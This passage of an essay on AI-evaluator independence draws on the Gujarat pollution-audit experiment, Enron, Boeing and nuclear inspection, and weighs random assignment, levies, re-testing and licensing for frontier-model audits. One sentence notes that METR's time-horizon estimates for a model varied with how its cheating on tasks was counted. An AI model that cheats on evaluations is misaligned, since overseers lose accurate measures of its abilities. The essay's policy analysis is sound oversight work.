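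Better information changed what plants did only where someone was prepared to act on it. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because mainly the worst polluters cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by a factor of less than one and a half.

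### What the design can and cannot tell apart

The researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and re-measurement together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed or whether any would have worked alone. They doubt that any would have. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and an auditor who still depends on plants for work will want a reputation for leniency even with some checks.

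The bonus is easier to isolate because it started a year later. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the rest. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, but something else may have changed between the two years. There is also tentative evidence for re-measurement, since auditors under the old rules became more accurate after the engineers had recently checked one of their plants.

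In Gujarat, nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules, so the difference was not due to the new rules attracting more honest firms. Much of the argument about AI evaluators concerns their past employers and their spouses, but the reports in Gujarat changed a great deal even though the firms stayed the same.

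Gujarat adopted a version of the reform in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can choose the match. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that somebody must also double-check the auditors' work. Plants still pay, but at a fixed rate. Money from the audited company seems to do less harm when the company can't decide who gets it or how much.

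### Lessons from ratings, accounts, aircraft and reactors

The most detailed attempt to apply other industries' experience to AI comes from AVERI, the institute that ran a blind test of a Google model. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to be OpenAI's policy chief (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues 2026) calls for outsiders with deep access to verify developers' claims about safety and security. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would gain work and influence from such a system but also know better than most people what goes wrong in the present one.

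Credit-rating agencies can have a lot of business to lose, because companies that issue bonds usually pay them to rate how likely the companies are to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general got agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to pay only when it likes the rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

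An AI evaluator could similarly get its funding from someone who would suffer if it were wrong, such as an insurer or a large business customer. Brundage and colleagues find insurers promising for this reason, though they expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the uncertain dangers of developing it. An insurer that could never cover the losses from a catastrophe has little financial reason to investigate how likely one is.

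Financial auditing shows the danger of letting auditors sell other services to the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting before Enron collapsed. Its staff were partly checking work that their own firm had helped design. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 restricted which other services auditors could sell to audit clients. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects auditors and can punish them.

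Changing the partner reduces familiarity with the client, but the firm can still lose that client's fee. Three former heads of the American securities regulator wanted companies to change the whole firm periodically, but Congress didn't require it. Gujarat's old rules required plants to do this, but auditors still faked their readings, presumably because the next plant also wanted a favorable report. Inspection has also had mixed results. PCAOB inspectors uncover problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they keep finding audits that complete the required steps with too little attention to detail.

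For AI evaluators, the consulting rule currently matters more than rotation. Under a rule like the one in Sarbanes–Oxley, Apollo, which has a monitoring product, and Goodfire would have to choose whether to sell to a given developer or evaluate it.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of leaving certification to the people who know the product best. The American aviation regulator delegated more and more of the work until Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, and they had expertise and full access, but they reported to a boss who wanted the plane finished. In internal surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems in 2020.

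Nuclear regulation offers a better model for evaluators who work inside a company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each operating plant. Federal rules give them the same access as regular plant employees and forbid staff from warning colleagues that an inspector is coming. The plants' owners fund most of the commission through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their inspectors or withhold the money after a bad report. METR's staff at Anthropic have similar access, but Anthropic granted it and can revoke it.

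### Matching each rule to a tie

No single rule deals with every tie between an evaluator and a developer. Evaluators who are barred from owning shares in a developer may still want it to invite them back. A right of access would make them less dependent on invitations, but it wouldn't address personal ties, such as marriage to one of the developer's employees.

| Rule | Tie it weakens | What can still go wrong |
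|---|---|---|
| A third body assigns the evaluator | Dependence on the developer's next invitation | The third body may have favourites of its own |
| A levy or pooled fund pays | Fees, free tokens and reliance on a few donors | Whoever controls the fund can punish an evaluator |
| A second evaluator repeats some tests | Any tie strong enough to change a result | Both evaluators may have the same blind spot |
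| Cooling-off periods | Past jobs and hopes of future ones | Fewer qualified people, and friendships that outlast the period |
| A legal right of access | Fear of being shut out | Disputes over what the evaluator needs to see |
| A licence that a public body can revoke | Any tie that the licensing body is willing to investigate | Political pressure on the licensing body |

Assigning evaluators to developers, instead of letting developers choose them, is probably the most effective safeguard against capture. It prevents a developer from dropping a critic and stops developers from gradually filling the field with the most lenient evaluators. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, proposes a modest step in this direction, in which public bodies would broker relationships between evaluators and AI companies. But a broker that only makes introductions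 leaves the choice with the developer, so the broker would need the power to choose the evaluator.

An evaluator needs weeks to learn a developer's systems, so reassigning evaluators by a new draw every year would waste much of their time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client. A nonrenewable term of, say, three years would let an evaluator build knowledge without worrying about whether the developer wants it back.

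Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to fees from the audited company, including industry levies and pools run by a regulator, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence. They still want progress by the end of 2026, before the present arrangements become too established to change. Even a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $50 million from a company with annual sales of $50 billion, more than three times CAISI's 2026 budget including its loan. The levy would have to cover computing as well as salaries, or evaluators would still need free tokens from developers.

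Re-testing is the easiest rule to introduce, since it needs no new law when a model's weights are available for download. For closed models, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a separate auditor equivalent access to redo the audit. As in Gujarat, the first evaluator shouldn't know in advance which results someone will check. Re-testing is also one of the few rules that could catch an undisclosed bias.

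Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Because a long period could exclude too many experts, they would let someone who recently left a developer work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. This is a sensible compromise, much like the cardiologists' rule on voting, but it wouldn't stop an evaluator from hoping for a future job with a developer. A promise from developers not to recruit their assessors would do more to address that problem.

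The right of access is closest to becoming law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the first American statute to require independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and annual audits start in 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer must give its auditor all materials "reasonably necessary to complete the audit", including unredacted versions of documents it has published. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports on the proposed Assure Act, which would put outside auditors inside the companies.

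Illinois's rules have two weaknesses. The developer still hires the auditor, so an auditor with a legal right to the files may go easy on the company to keep next year's contract. DLA Piper (2026) also points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer has to keep it. If only the developer reads the full version, a lenient auditor is unlikely to be found out.

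### Licensing private auditors

The draft Great American AI Act, which would also give CAISI a statutory basis, goes further. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. The second check is important because a developer can easily comply with a framework that requires very little.

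Auditors would report to CAISI, which could revoke a licence for a serious failure of independence. Audits would happen twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked for one, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the draft, prefers private auditors to a federal inspectorate. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) argues that private organisations are more agile than a regulator and can use the same technology as the companies they audit. They can also pay more than the civil service.

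However, the arrangement looks much like the one that failed in Gujarat. There too, a public body licensed the auditors, received their reports and could strike them off, while the plant chose its auditor. Twice-yearly audits would then give a lenient auditor two chances to please its client. A short amendment requiring CAISI to draw each developer's auditor by lot from the licence holders and set the fee would be part of the remedy. The draft already lets CAISI collect fees from large developers, so adding a common fund might not be difficult.

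The draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. There is a good argument for this, because a small non-profit could never pay for the damage a widely used model might do, and without protection it might refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. But an auditor who can't lose money over a careless audit has less reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow good practice, and they warn against a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable.

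Brundage and colleagues would also make the licensing body independent of any single government. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. If CAISI had been licensing auditors in April 2026, the officials who forced out its director could also have pressed it to reject an evaluator they considered too close to Anthropic or to effective altruism. A board shared among governments would be harder for any one of them to pressure. The drawback is that several governments would first have to agree to create the body, and they have been slow to reach even much smaller agreements.

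They also propose four levels of assurance to show readers how much an audit relies on the company's word. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels out of reach for now and place the best work as of January 2026 at the lowest. Honestly labeling each audit with its level would protect readers even if none of the evaluators' ties changed.

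### Where the comparison with pollution fails

Two competent evaluators may get different results for the same AI model, whereas two competent engineers who measure the same chimney in the same week should get roughly the same number. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold, depending on how it counted the model's cheating. If a second evaluator had counted the cheating differently, the gap between their results would not have shown that either was biased.

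The Gujarat bonus is dangerous to copy for AI evaluators. In Gujarat, auditors earned more for matching the engineers' readings, which were close to the truth. If AI evaluators earned more for matching one another, they would have good reason to run the standard tests and keep quiet about an odd result that only they found. A fund could instead reward things a checker can verify, such as complete logs, a correct description of the access, and results that someone else can reproduce with the same settings.

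Evaluation methods also go out of date. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A pollution limit can stay in force for decades, but a licensing body that fixes a list of approved AI tests could find within a year that models pass all of them and that the main danger is something the tests don't measure.

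The small size of the field causes more trouble for random assignment. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, so drawing one at random was easy. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI. If a strict body drew lots for an evaluator of Anthropic, it would exclude Goodfire, which has had investment from Anthropic; Transluce, which got about a third of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic's employees; and METR, which has just hired someone from Anthropic's safety team. That would leave Apollo, SecureBio and a few others that may not have the right skills for the job.

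The small number of developers also makes it hard for an evaluator to avoid depending on each of its clients. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15% of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to the auditor's independence. An evaluator that earned equal fees from five developers and had no other income would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold for AI might have to be higher. That is realistic, but the evaluator would be just as dependent under a higher threshold. Paying evaluators from a common fund would avoid the problem.

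Random checks also work less well when an evaluator produces few reports. A Gujarat audit team with its full quota of 15 plants made about 45 visits a year, so if one in five visits was checked, it could expect about nine checks. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that publishes five reports a year could expect one. For checks to have the same effect, a second evaluator would have to repeat a much larger share of the work. When a model could help someone build a weapon, each repetition gives more people access to something dangerous. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study of nine auditing regimes in other industries, which found that public bodies, or private ones they appoint, tend to be more involved where the risks are high and the information is sensitive. For example, AISI or CAISI could re-test private evaluators' work on biological weapons, while private organisations checked each other's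 work in other areas.

Finally, companies can weaken a mandate or turn it to their advantage. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement for AI developers, but the requirement disappeared after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. Illinois kept its requirement despite strong lobbying from other technology companies. A mandate that survives can still achieve little if the auditor checks only whether the company did what it said it would do. Even a strict mandate could protect existing evaluators from competition, since they would probably help write the licensing standards, which newcomers with different methods might not meet.

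Transformer notes that the draft Great American AI Act would not require developers to carry out their auditors' recommendations. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, but a developer that followed the law's procedures could still release a model after receiving an accurate and alarming report on it. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants reduced their pollution when the regulator might cut off their electricity.

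### The case for letting companies police themselves

The White House prefers that the industry police itself. An official gave Curi the best reason for this: the companies know more about AI than anyone else and understand what the government's voluntary framework requires of them. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said. The official's view is that if the companies think the situation is so dire, they are free to hold back their own models. They can also do so right away, whereas a law takes years and may regulate the wrong thing by the time it passes.

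The argument about expertise is correct but doesn't settle the matter. Gujarat's plants presumably knew more than anybody about their own chimneys, and Boeing knew more than the regulator about its aircraft, but both had a reason not to share what they knew. A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rivals, so it may not dare to hold back even if it wants to. Henry Papadatos, the head of SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but rests only on their goodwill.

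Developers have also made proposals. Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Competitors would be highly qualified reviewers with a strong incentive to find flaws. But they might also exaggerate those flaws or copy the design, and some people doubt that companies competing so fiercely would agree to the reviews. The idea might work for a narrow task, such as trying to break a rival's published safeguards, where anyone can check whether the attack succeeded.

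CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed a plan to make AI companies submit their technology to outside safety reviews. A company's best reason to want this is that a legal duty would also bind its competitors, so careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage. Large developers can also afford audits more easily than small ones. That is a reason to set the threshold high, as the draft Act does, and to find out whether OpenAI would still support the plan if it couldn't choose the auditor.

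The evaluators' best argument for AVERI's kind of audit is that much of what the public needs to know is legitimately secret. If important documents contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack, the company can't publish them, so someone outside the company has to read them and report honestly on what they contain. Evaluators would benefit from a law requiring such audits, but it is hard to think of another way to inform the public.

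The government's position has also begun to shift. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reported on 6 December that AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Several, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If each company picks its own auditor and negotiates the fee, they will repeat the arrangement Gujarat had before 2009. The companies could improve on it without waiting for Congress by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors at random.
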